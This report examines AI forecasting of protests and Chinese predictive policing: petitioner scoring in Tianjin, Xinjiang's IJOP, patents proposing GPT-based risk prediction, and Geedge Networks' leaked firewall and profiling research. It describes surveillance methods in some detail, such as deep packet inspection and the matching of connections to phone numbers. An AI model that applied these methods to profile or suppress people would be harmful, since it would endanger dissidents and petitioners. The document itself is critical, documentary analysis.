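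Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little English-language coverage. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of 120 cases from four heavily covered countries, missing all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Both models seem to have based their predictions on the country's reputation instead of its current situation. They received only the country's name and the dates, so the comparison was uneven. But when Nemkova also gave them three months of event counts, their scores fell to 0.25 for Llama and 0.17 for GPT-4o.

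*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) describes a late-2025 test of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025. Without news, the models correctly answered 84% to 88% of geopolitics questions and 64% to 72% of politics questions. With up to ten news snippets per question, GPT-5 improved from 64% to 72% on politics, but three of the four models got worse on geopolitics. Each category had only 25 questions, so a single answer changed a model's score by four percentage points. The study had no human baseline.

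One model correctly forecast that tariffs on China were unlikely to exceed 150% by the end of June, then reversed its forecast after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely. A system that reads calls to protest could make the same mistake, because some announced marches never take place.

Researchers have since put much stronger systems through harder tests. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) sets up a continuing contest on questions that nobody can yet answer, so a model cannot have learned the outcome in training. Some of the questions come from ACLED, a project that records political violence and protests worldwide. One is whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In the first round, superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, clearly beat the best of 17 models, which included Claude 3.5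 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the problem too. Contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid it because people and programs answer the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, ten professional forecasters on the platform beat a team of the ten best bots by a clear margin. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that their lead that summer was too small to be statistically significant, although four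 of the ten still outscored every individual bot. An AI also won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time that year, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

These results show better than Nemkova's what AI can now do with political questions in general, but how well it forecasts protests remains uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's ranking combines the ACLED questions with others about share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia, so a system could do well overall without being good at protests. A system can also extrapolate a whole country's monthly count from earlier months, but a new movement has no such history.

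### Why revolutions come as a surprise

The protests that governments fear most may also be the hardest to forecast. The economist Timur Kuran argued this in *Now Out of Never* (1991), after the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe had surprised even the region's dissidents. He reasoned that people in a repressive state often hide their dislike of the government because opposing it openly is dangerous. The danger falls as more people join the opposition, so each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be in open opposition before they will join. Outsiders can't observe these thresholds, and people may not know their own.

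Suppose ten people will each join a protest once the share of the group protesting reaches their personal threshold, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first protests alone, which puts open opposition at 10%, and nobody else joins. If a bad encounter with an official then lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%, that person joins too. Opposition rises to 20%, which is enough for the third person, who brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. But if the third person's threshold had been 30%, the same encounter would have produced a protest of two. Before the encounter, the two groups would have looked identical, with one protester in each.

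Access to private messages would weaken the premise that people's real opinions are hidden, because a state could learn from them how many citizens disliked it if they wrote freely. But people who suspect surveillance are likely to be as guarded in their messages as they are in public. Dislike also differs from a person's threshold for protesting, since two people who loathe the government equally may need to see very different numbers of others march before they join.

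Location data could reveal something about people's thresholds, because phone records from earlier protests would show who arrived while the crowd was small and who waited until it was large. This method depends on earlier protests, so it would work worst where fear has kept people from protesting. Thresholds also change, and someone who has stayed at home for years may go out the day after police kill a neighbour. Location data would also show a crowd growing once it began to gather, but that would be detecting a protest rather than forecasting one.

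If tiny differences have enormous effects, a better model would help little. In the example, a forecaster would need to know one person's threshold to within ten percentage points to predict whether a protest would stop at two people or become a revolution, and no algorithm can infer that from data that don't contain it. A good model might still detect that a society is close to a tipping point and put the chance of a revolution this year at 5% instead of 0.5%. That warning would be valuable to a government deciding whether to reform, but the police couldn't use it to decide which day to act.

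Kuran's argument applies mainly to countries where open dissent is dangerous. Where people can complain without much risk, they tell pollsters what they think and advertise their marches, which is why EMBERS could forecast so many protests from public announcements.

### What can be forecast at present

How far ahead a model can forecast protest depends on where the date comes from. Over a day or two, a model can do moderately well by assuming that current unrest will continue. A week ahead, as in Bolivia, it may be only slightly better than the base rate unless organisers have announced a date. A year ahead, models can rank countries by risk. Estimating whether an event will happen is also a separate skill from estimating when. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) scored six leading language models on both, using five real social events. The best model scored 75 out of 100 overall,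 where a trivial answer would score 50, and some models estimated probabilities well but timing poorly.

Forecasts for a whole country are easier than forecasts for a street or district, partly because sources often omit the exact location. More than 90% of the Bolivian headlines did not name the road, so the researchers had to treat all six routes as one target. Press coverage, which limits what a model can learn, also varies greatly between countries. Nemkova counted 0.29 English-language articles per conflict event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel. A government with its own police reports would depend less on the press than an outside forecaster would.

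Announced protests remain the easiest to forecast. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025) still relies on searching news articles for future dates, including relative ones such as "next Wednesday". Continuing and recurring protests are harder to forecast, and spontaneous ones are the hardest. The state itself may trigger a spontaneous protest. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) found that recent, visible violence by the authorities was the best predictor of escalation in the 2024 uprising.

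A government that wants to preempt a protest needs to know whether people will march, whether they would still march if police arrested the organisers, and whether the arrests would bring out a larger crowd. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions like the last two among those that AI forecasters have not yet been shown to answer well.

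## Chinese police software that scores petitioners and warns of unrest

EMBERS and the models that followed it forecast protests, but police software in China more often estimates which individuals on police lists will travel, gather or complain, so that officers can reach them first. The software depends on a large workforce, much of which existed before it, to supply information and respond to its alerts.

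### Grid workers and petitioners

Stability maintenance, the Chinese state's work of preventing and containing unrest, took its present form after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The Communist Party wanted to avoid a repeat and spent the next 30 years learning to act earlier, the political scientist Minxin Pei told Cheung (2024) in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*. The 2008 Beijing Olympics prompted the Party to step up this work. It came to treat stability maintenance as an overriding priority and put enormous resources into watching dissidents and breaking up protests, according to Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

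Grid workers do much of the daily work. Local governments divide neighbourhoods into grids of about 1,000 people, or 300 households, and pay someone to patrol each one and report problems through a smartphone app. The reports cover sanitation, traffic, public safety and signs of unrest. The city of Beijing first tried the system in 2004, and the national government extended it to the whole country about a decade later. It helped officials enforce lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic, Pei told Parete (2024), in *China's Sentinel State*. In ordinary times it works less well than intended, because local governments must find the money for wages and struggle to combine the workers' reports.

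Petitioners are among the people this system watches most closely. The most determined take their complaints about local officials to Beijing. According to *An Invisible Cage* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022), a New York Times report, local officials want to stop these trips because a petitioner in the capital can embarrass them or expose wrongdoing, and the central government does not want aggrieved people gathering there. The police therefore treat a train ticket to Beijing as an early sign of protest, even if the traveller is one elderly man like Zhang Yuqiao, who was 74 at the time of the report and had spent most of his adult life seeking compensation for the torture of his parents during the Cultural Revolution.

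Petitioners also tend to become more desperate over time, because the complaints system rarely resolves their cases. Associated Press (2025) reported on the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who want to stop local officials from seizing their acre and a half of land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to reach Beijing 20 times in a few years, and masked men have seized them, often before they set out, according to the agency's text reposted by Voice for Tibet as *US tech companies enabled the surveillance and detention of hundreds of thousands*.

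### The Police Cloud

In 2015 China's Ministry of Public Security told police forces to pool their data and build provincial databases known as Police Clouds. Human Rights Watch's *China: Police 'Big Data' Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017) examined tender documents for these systems from Shandong, Jiangsu and Tianjin. Police in Weihai, a city in Shandong, planned to combine 63 types of their own data with 115 types from 43 other departments and industries. The data included patients' illnesses, the contents of parcels, social media usernames, and petitioners' names and the causes of their complaints.

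Officers could use the combined data to find people they did not yet know about. In Jinan, they would be able to search for anyone who had travelled with a "person of concern" twice, or gone to internet cafes with such a person more than twice. Tianjin's version, the most expensive at about $4 million, was meant to track persistent petitioners, people with "extreme thoughts" and Uyghurs from southern Xinjiang. The ministry also had a national list of seven categories of "focus personnel", which included petitioners alongside wanted criminals and terrorism suspects. Nobody on the list had a legal right to know about it or to appeal.

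One Shandong system, "Morning at 8", sent officers a daily message about focus personnel who had entered their area. According to a provincial newspaper, the system texted a local police station in September 2015 when a drug user called Mai checked into a hotel. Officers visited him, found that his sister had been convicted or otherwise penalized for "endangering state security", and placed him under closer monitoring.

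This case reaches the fourth level of the scale of evidence because a specific alert led to a specific police visit. But the case was unrelated to protest, and the newspaper was describing a success. Academics who had studied these systems, by contrast, reported that other agencies resisted handing over data, frontline officers entered it carelessly, and few police knew how to analyse it.

### Scoring petitioners in Tianjin

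In 2022 Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, sold Tianjin's police software aimed at petitioners. Mozur and colleagues based their account of the sale on procurement documents they got from IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry.

The software scored how likely each petitioner was to travel to Beijing, an hour or two away by road. It based the score on the person's family and social relationships, past trips and personal circumstances. Officers could add a description of the person's temperament, such as "paranoid", "meticulous" or "short tempered". Another feature was for petitioners who regularly changed vehicles to avoid detection.

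Some of the scoring rules counted misfortune against people. The procurement document called for a higher risk level if someone had "low social status" or had been through "a major tragedy". Many people petition because officials mishandled a fatal accident or neglected their case, so the event that gave them a grievance also made them more suspect. The rule may predict quite accurately who will petition, but it would also direct police towards the people with most reason to complain.

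The early version of the software probably worked more like a form on which each answer adds points than like machine learning. According to the procurement document, the data would be used to train machine-learning models in the future. Mozur and colleagues do not report how much each factor counted, or whether anyone checked the scores against the trips petitioners made.

They also don't report what officers did about any particular score. Tianjin's police ran the system with police in Beijing and the surrounding province of Hebei, which would make it easier to intercept someone on the way. Suzanne Scoggins, who studies Chinese policing at Clark University, told the reporters that Chinese officers often give priority to alerts about protest and other political problems. Their superiors judge them on how quickly they respond to automated alarms and how well they prevent protests, so an officer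 has little to gain by ignoring a doubtful alarm.

Police bought the Tianjin software and appear to have used it, but the evidence does not connect it to a detention. Zhang's experience shows what such an alert might lead to. Whenever he turned off his phone, officers came to his house to check that he had not left for Beijing. But he lived in Shandong, not Tianjin, and nobody has established whether software or a person prompted the visits.

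Other products use simpler rules. A system from Yitu, another Chinese company, let police create an alarm by filling in blanks, for instance to alert them when four people with a history of protest entered the same park. In 2020, police in Nanning bought software that could look for more than three listed people checking into the same hotel or nearby ones. Hikvision's technical documents listed alarms for "unlawful assembly, procession, demonstration" and for threats to petition, according to a Guardian report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2022). Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* described a camera system from Hikvision's competitor Dahua that could alert police when someone held up a banner for long enough. The hotel alarm might give police a day's notice of a protest, but the banner alarm can only detect one that has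 begun.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The clearest evidence that software led to detentions comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The authorities there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which they presented as a defence against terrorism, to monitor the whole population, not only people who might protest. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The examination covered the app's pages and code, but not the central system.

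The platform collected data from checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations, electricity meters and officials' visits to people's homes. It flagged people for using a phone registered to somebody else, staying abroad "for too long", leaving their registered area without permission or using more electricity than normal. Officials could also investigate a relative of someone who had recently obtained a new phone number. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treated avoiding one's front door as a warning sign. Much of this appeared to work through simple if-then rules. For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, the system prompted an official to investigate.

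Being flagged did not automatically send someone to a camp. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, for example, the platform sent an official the meter reading, and the official visited to find out why. The app listed possible explanations, including new appliances, building work and "no explanation". The official then decided whether to refer the person for an in-depth police investigation. At checkpoints, where the system could recognise people by their faces, identity cards or phones, officers had more direct instructions, which could be to collect information from a person, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

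Leaked official bulletins from June 2017 show how the lists moved through the Party. One screening identified 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. In a signed, handwritten note on Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), the official Zhu Hailun asked staff to send the bulletin quickly to local Party security chiefs so they could arrange checks.

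Another bulletin covers one week in southern Xinjiang. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and after checking them officials sent 15,683 to "education and training" and criminally detained 706, according to the translation in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14 English* (2019). About two-thirds of those flagged thus lost their liberty within days. Officials put a further 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication" and said the centres provided vocational training to prevent terrorism, according to ICIJ, the network of journalists that published them.

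The share varied greatly from place to place. Officials in Hotan detained or interned 92% of the people flagged there, compared with 32% in Kezhou. The platform may have flagged different kinds of people in the two prefectures, or local officials may have applied different standards. The investigations were supposed to separate dangerous people from those who were merely unusual, but they cleared few of the people flagged in Hotan.

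Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) describes one case. A roadside camera recorded a Uyghur man's number plate, software matched the plate to his identity number, and the nearest police station received an alert marked "immediate arrest". The authorities considered him suspicious because he had links abroad. Others ended up under a kind of house arrest. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. Police advised him to keep away from public places, and he began staying at home.

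The Xinjiang platform therefore reaches the fourth level of the scale. It is much harder to say whether it prevented protest, because the authorities were detaining huge numbers of people and had also filled the region with police stations and checkpoints. Planning protests was not the platform's basis for selecting people. According to IFEX, a free expression network, Human Rights Watch later analysed a list of detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had led to the detention of the vast majority for lawful, everyday behaviour.

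### Patents for predicting unrest

Since 2025 Chinese institutions have proposed adding newer AI to these systems. The government encourages them through its "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy and society. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, included in the initiative "early warning systems" for security that combine people and software. China Media Project, a research group, reviewed a series of the resulting patents in February 2026.

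The Fujian Police Academy's system would analyse sound sensors, cameras and official reports to find an abnormal build-up of people that might become a mass incident, the official term for protests, strikes and riots. When it missed one, it would re-analyse the recordings to improve. It would detect crowds that were already forming, though the academy describes it as a source of advance warning. Police could still use it to disperse a small crowd before it grew. In 2018 the Chinese People's Public Security University published a similar tool, *Public area crowd gathering early warning method and system*, and Yasen, Jin and Li (2025) argued for real-time detection of mass gatherings. Such tools may also have ordinary safety uses, such as preventing a crush.

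A law and politics university in Chongqing designed its system for petitioners in particular. Microphones and cameras in places where citizens meet officials would look for signs of heightened emotion and alert the police. The system would also assess the person's life, and would treat any of the following as high risk:

- posting inflammatory comments on social media more than three times in a month
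- having no steady job for over a year, or no social security
- being homeless
- staying indoors for seven days or more

Any of these might accompany despair, but they also describe many people who are ill, poor or caring for a relative. The university's choice of seven days is especially hard to defend as a forecast of protest, since someone who never leaves home is not travelling to Beijing to petition. It makes more sense if the aim is to find anyone who might cause any kind of trouble.

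Guizhou Normal University proposed using OpenAI's GPT models as a "core reasoning tool" to predict "social governance incidents". The system would read reports on a person's personality, long-term emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences", along with any criminal record, drug use, serious mental illness or family conflict. The university did not specify how to measure the cultural influences. OpenAI has blocked individual users in China since 2024, but Chinese businesses can access its models through Microsoft's Azure service. China Media Project thinks developers are more likely to use Chinese models, partly because sending police data to a foreign company risks a leak.

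All three patents are at the first level of the scale. They show what police academies and universities think the state wants, and some may never become working systems. In Nemkova's tests of conflict forecasting, language models seemed to rely more on a country's reputation than on its situation. The Guizhou proposal faces the same problem, since a model could easily rely on a person's reputation when their file includes "criminal record" and "family conflict."

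After a driver killed 35 people in Zhuhai in November 2024, a senior Party official called for "accurate predictions, precise warnings, and precise preventive measures", according to Radio Free Asia's *China plans big data warning system to prevent public killings*. Kung Hsiang-sheng, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, said software could catch such an attacker only if he announced his plan in advance, and that police "can't investigate anyone who sounds disgruntled on the internet".

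### Why most alerts would be false

A hypothetical example illustrates Kung's point. Suppose 100 people in a city of 1,000,000 will organise a protest this year, and police software flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented and assume unusually accurate software.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will organise a protest | 90 | 10 | 100 |
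| Will not | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The software flags 10,089 people, and 90 of them are organisers. Its precision is just under 0.9%, so more than 99 in every 100 flags are wrong. Because only one person in 10,000 is an organiser, even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half its flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 people who are not organisers.

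The flags would still be useful to the police. If officers picked 10,089 residents at random, they would expect to find one organiser, so the software does about 90 times better than chance. It also narrows a million people down to a number the grid system could handle. With one grid worker per 1,000 residents, each worker would have about ten people to check.

Police can improve the precision by looking only at people already under suspicion. Suppose the city has 10,000 known petitioners, and 50 of the 100 organisers are among them. The same software would flag 45 of those organisers and about 100 other petitioners, so nearly a third of its flags would be right. This may be one reason so many Chinese systems start from police lists. However, the software would miss the other 50 organisers, because they have not petitioned before.

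A state may accept a high rate of false alarms because most of the harm falls on other people. A wrongly flagged person in China usually can't find out why the police came, let alone sue them, while an official who misses a protest may suffer for it. False alarms can even help the state. Noam Yuchtman, an economist who has studied Chinese surveillance, told Mozur and colleagues that a system that often sends police to people's doors "can work pretty well" at discouraging unrest where officials face no real political accountability. On this view, the visits deter people whether or not the predictions were right. Measuring the software's accuracy therefore can't show whether surveillance discourages unrest, though statistical studies can test this.

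However, the software also creates some problems for the state. One Xinjiang official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red. False alarms leave officers less time for genuine warnings. Unjustified visits can also create grievances, and Zhang, who first petitioned about his parents, later petitioned about how police treated his family too.

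### Informants against algorithms

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei argues that Chinese surveillance relies above all on people. He estimates from local government yearbooks that China has as many as 15 million informants. Most are civilians who seem to report to local Party organisations. About 97% of their information concerns general conditions in society, such as trouble that may be developing, and the other 3% concerns "enemies" such as dissidents or members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The police run other informants directly. A police record from Shaanxi province indicates that about 10% of these infiltrate gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40% watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and the rest pass on whatever they hear.

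Pei thinks surveillance technology is easier to defeat than informants. A mask can confuse a facial recognition camera, and a phone wrapped in foil can't be tracked, but people can't easily tell which colleague or taxi driver is an informant. Technology is also expensive. Local governments pay about 85% of the domestic security budget, and dust means the cameras need regular cleaning. If money runs short, he expects the technology to be affected first.

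Pei's examples of evasion are less convincing where a missing signal is suspicious. When Zhang turned off his phone, officers came to his door. The Xinjiang platform sent officials to investigate phones and vehicles that had gone "off-grid", and the Tianjin software had a feature for petitioners who tried to evade detection. These measures work because there are enough people to follow up, which supports Pei's emphasis on labour, but without the technology nobody would have known so quickly where to send them.

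Pei accepts much of this. He told Cheung that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had far more staff than its Chinese equivalent, but he considers China's system more powerful because of its technology. Police in Shanghai can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as the traveller switches on a phone. Software also lets officials supervise their own workforce. The Xinjiang app, for example, scored local officials on how well they completed their tasks. Newer AI could strengthen this side of the system by sorting grid workers' reports, a job Pei describes as very difficult, but it would not replace the people who make home visits.

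The most serious weakness Pei identifies is that China's system, including both its people and its software, watches known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones. He estimates that police lists cover a little under 1% of the population, and thinks that an increase to 2%, perhaps after a rise in unemployment, could overwhelm the system. In November 2022, protests against Covid-19 lockdowns in several cities surprised the government despite its cameras and millions of informants. By Pei's account, they began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and the authorities in Shanghai lost time waiting for instructions from Beijing.

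## Geedge Networks and the spread of predictive surveillance

Pei mainly criticizes Chinese surveillance for watching people the police already know about and missing everyone else. Police could try to find the others by searching a whole population's internet traffic for signs of who might cause trouble. Leaked files indicate that researchers at Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship and monitoring equipment, were exploring this idea in 2024. Geedge has supplied at least four foreign governments, but there is no evidence that it exported the predictive work.

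### The leak

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist known as the father of China's Great Firewall, co-founded Geedge in 2018. The Great Firewall is a set of systems that filter internet traffic in China and block many foreign websites. Wu reports in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that many of Geedge's engineers, including its chief technology officer, came from MESA Lab, a research group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

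On 11 September 2025 the hacktivist collective Enlace Hacktivista published about 600 gigabytes of files from the company and the lab. According to *Geedge Cases*, by Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, a store of software packages makes up about four-fifths of the leak. The rest includes source code, internal documents and the tickets that staff used to track their work.

The documents leaked in 2024, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The research group InterSecLab spent about nine months indexing, translating and analysing them, working with Amnesty International, the activist group Justice For Myanmar, the Tor Project and journalists from Canada, Germany, Austria and the Netherlands. The first reports came out a few days before the documents were released to the public.

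Those reports relied on the documents rather than the code. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is the first published analysis of the firewall's code. According to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, the research showed that the Chinese government uses Geedge's main product as one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems. This is good evidence that the files are genuine and that Geedge makes working equipment, but it is not evidence of whether the company's predictive research succeeded.

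### From internet traffic to a phone number

Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, hardware and software that internet providers install in their data centres. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) uses the company's network diagrams to explain how the system works in Myanmar. A device taps the incoming fibre-optic cable and copies all the traffic passing through it. Geedge's machines inspect, filter and log the traffic, then send the logs to a separate group of servers for analysis. Officials at two command centres can consult the results and set blocking rules for providers across the country.

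The method is called deep packet inspection. Data cross the internet in small packets, each carrying an address and some content. A router needs only the address to deliver a packet, but deep packet inspection also examines the content and the pattern of the traffic. These often reveal which app produced a packet, even if the message inside is unreadable.

Most websites and messaging apps now encrypt their content, which limits what the gateway can read. However, a device usually sends the website's name unencrypted when it opens an encrypted connection, so the operator can still see which site someone visited. Geedge also advertises a way to decrypt some encrypted traffic. Where decryption fails, the gateway records details about the connection and uses them to analyse the person's online behaviour.

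Mobile operators keep reassigning internet addresses among their customers, so a log of connections alone does not identify anyone. The operator's login system, however, records which address each phone has been given. Lantern's *CyberNarrator / vpn-thwarting* describes a Geedge component in Pakistan that reads these login records from four mobile operators and matches each connection to a phone number, refreshing the matches about every ten seconds. The gateway's standard log also has fields for the phone number, SIM card identifier and handset identifier, according to Lantern (2026).

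Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, used an AI model to extract these details from the leak, so some may be wrong. But the central claim fits what others found. InterSecLab lists real-time monitoring of mobile subscribers among the system's capabilities, and Justice For Myanmar reports that the system can locate subscribers by the mobile network cell they are using.

An operator with all these records could see that a phone had used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides traffic from censors, had then connected to the messaging app Signal, and was in central Yangon that evening. This is monitoring because it describes what the phone's owner has already done.

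Other designs in the files came closer to forecasting. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* describes a feature in development that would alert officials when a chosen person entered a chosen area. The system would also keep a changing list of "high-risk" users, such as people who often replaced their SIM cards, made international calls or used foreign social media, though migrant workers and exporters do some of these things too.

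Another design would map a monitored group's location and detect unusual gatherings. Like the crowd sensors in the Fujian Police Academy's patent, it would mainly detect gatherings that had already begun, although Human Rights in China describes it as a way to predict large protests. There is no evidence that any police force has used it.

### Using language models to anticipate behaviour

The evidence that Geedge worked on prediction comes from minutes and progress reports of its research teams, which Vanderbilt University researchers Benson and Goldstein (2026) examined in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*. The teams were studying how large language models could combine people's location histories, social contacts, browsing and other intercepted data. They discussed linking users' physical movements to their online activity in real time and on a large scale. They aimed to build behavioural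 profiles of people considered "harmful" and to anticipate what they might do next, and with whom. The teams also tried to connect people's movements with the films they watched and the books they read, according to an NDTV report based on one in The New York Times.

A hypothetical case shows why a language model might appeal to states that try to predict protests. Suppose someone reads several articles about unpaid wages at a factory, travels to the factory town twice and starts calling three of its former workers. Ordinary software would flag this only if a programmer had written a rule for that combination. A language model could summarise the whole record, suggesting that the person was helping to organise a wage protest and naming the three workers as likely participants. It could produce the same summary for a journalist, a lawyer or a worker's sister who did the same things for other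 reasons.

The work probably never got beyond research. The New York Times wrote that it "appears to be in the research stage", in a passage reproduced by FeedBagel, a news aggregator. Nothing in the Vanderbilt paper supports NDTV's much stronger claim that Geedge was "on the verge" of making the plot of a superhero film come true.

Nobody outside the company knows how accurate the profiles were, or whether its researchers tested them. Benson and Goldstein give no precision or recall figures, and they accept that the predictions may be weaker than the designers hoped. The latest files date from 2024, so Geedge may have since dropped the project or developed it much further.

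It is also unclear whom the researchers meant by "harmful". The Vanderbilt paper treats the work as a way to identify potential dissidents, which is plausible given the company's business. But Geedge's customers block other things too. On a mobile network in Quanzhou, China, the rules Sheffey and colleagues found covered fraudulent apps, gambling sites and software associated with prostitution. Some of the people Geedge wanted to profile may have been suspected scammers rather than possible protesters.

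Benson and Goldstein quote only a few short phrases from the files, so readers have to take much of this on trust. Their policy paper argues for stricter US export controls, which gives them a reason to stress both the threat and the effect of the controls. The files are public, however, so other researchers can check their interpretation.

Even a working version would probably raise far more false alarms than software that starts from a list of petitioners. If it covered a billion internet users and wrongly flagged 1% of those who posed no threat, it would produce about ten million false alarms.

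The predictive work therefore belongs at the first level of the scale of evidence, alongside the Chinese patents for predicting unrest. It is somewhat stronger evidence of intent than a patent, because the notes were internal and the company had no reason to impress anyone with them. The company also had access to the kind of data it would need, which a university applying for a patent might not have.

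### The chip shortage

Running language models over the records of a large population takes a lot of computing power, most of it from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. In October 2022 the United States banned the export of the most powerful GPUs to China. The American chipmaker Nvidia then designed slower versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits. A year later the United States restricted those as well. Demand was rising at the same time, as Chinese technology companies and state projects competed for the chips already in the country.

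According to Benson and Goldstein, Geedge's researchers mentioned "GPU limitations" in their 2024 notes and afterwards made two changes. One was to rely more on knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts as links between people, places and things. A graph might record who owns a phone, where that person lives and which number they often call. Ordinary processors can follow these links quickly, for example to find everyone within two calls of a known activist. But the search returns only connections already in the data and does not estimate what anyone will do.

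They also looked for ways to get more from the A800s they had, including "two-stage fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. Benson and Goldstein do not say what the two stages were.

They conclude that the shortage appears to have slowed the project. The order of events fits this explanation, and the researchers' own complaint about GPUs supports it. It is less clear how much of the shortage was due to American controls and how much to other Chinese companies buying the same chips. Geedge might have turned to knowledge graphs even without the shortage, because they suit the task of linking phones, people and places.

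The change may have mattered less to police than to the researchers. Much of what the police in Jinan wanted from their Police Cloud involved searching for existing connections, such as finding anyone who had travelled twice with a "person of concern". A knowledge graph could do that without a language model.

The supply of chips has since become less certain. The United States began to allow vetted Chinese customers to buy some more advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. According to the Vanderbilt paper, Chinese firms placed large orders, but Beijing blocked them to encourage domestic chipmakers and gain leverage in seeking better Western chips.

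### What Geedge exported

Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country that InterSecLab could not identify. The equipment it supplied monitors and censors internet traffic. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) reports that the equipment can filter websites, identify anonymous users by their online traces, and slow or cut off the internet in particular regions.

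The best-documented case is Myanmar, where the military seized power in February 2021. Geedge piloted its system there between June and November 2022. According to Justice For Myanmar, six telecommunications companies were using the system that year, and at least 13 were using it in 26 data centres by 2024. Geedge gave the military government a list of 55 apps to block first, including Signal and popular VPNs.

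One of the 13 companies, Frontiir, denied having the equipment on its premises, but InterSecLab and Justice For Myanmar concluded from the files that the denial was false. The owner of ATOM, another of the companies, would neither confirm nor deny using such systems. Geedge did not respond to the allegations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Company Response*.

In Pakistan, Geedge's technology runs the second version of a national firewall called the Web Monitoring System. The technology replaced equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine in 2023, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). A separate system intercepts phone calls and text messages and locates phones, using technology from the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion. Amnesty International estimates that this system lets the government spy on more than four million people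 at a time. Reports that merge the two systems overstate Geedge's part in Pakistani surveillance.

Sheffey and colleagues checked for censorship from inside some of these countries. They extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the leak and tried to reach each one. Networks blocked 3,131 of them in Myanmar and 113,796 in Pakistan. The test shows that these sites were censored, but not that Geedge's equipment blocked all of them. The researchers could not run the test in Ethiopia or Kazakhstan.

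Two large lists of websites in MESA Lab's code carry Geedge's codename for Ethiopia, and Sheffey and colleagues think the lists came from tapped network traffic. If so, some information about what Ethiopians viewed online reached the Chinese lab. The lists name websites rather than people, so they are not evidence that anyone in China profiled Ethiopian citizens. Benson and Goldstein warn that Chinese-built systems could give China hidden access to foreign data, but say that the Geedge documents do not show this happening.

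Officials could use the exported equipment against activists, but *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) found no direct evidence that anyone had used Geedge's technology to target activists, journalists or dissidents in Myanmar. The exports therefore reach the third level of the scale, as tools of monitoring and censorship, but not the fourth.

A government can use location records to do serious harm without predicting anyone's behaviour. After the coup, Myanmar's military obtained data from the Norwegian phone company Telenor, and Justice For Myanmar links information about phone use and location to the arrest and later execution of two pro-democracy activists, Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw. The data did not come from Geedge.

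Geedge's exports cover the first and last of the four steps of preemption, which are collecting data and intervening. Officials can use the gateway to block the apps that organisers rely on or cut off a district's internet before a march. They would still have to do the two middle steps themselves, judging whether a protest was coming and whether it was worth stopping.

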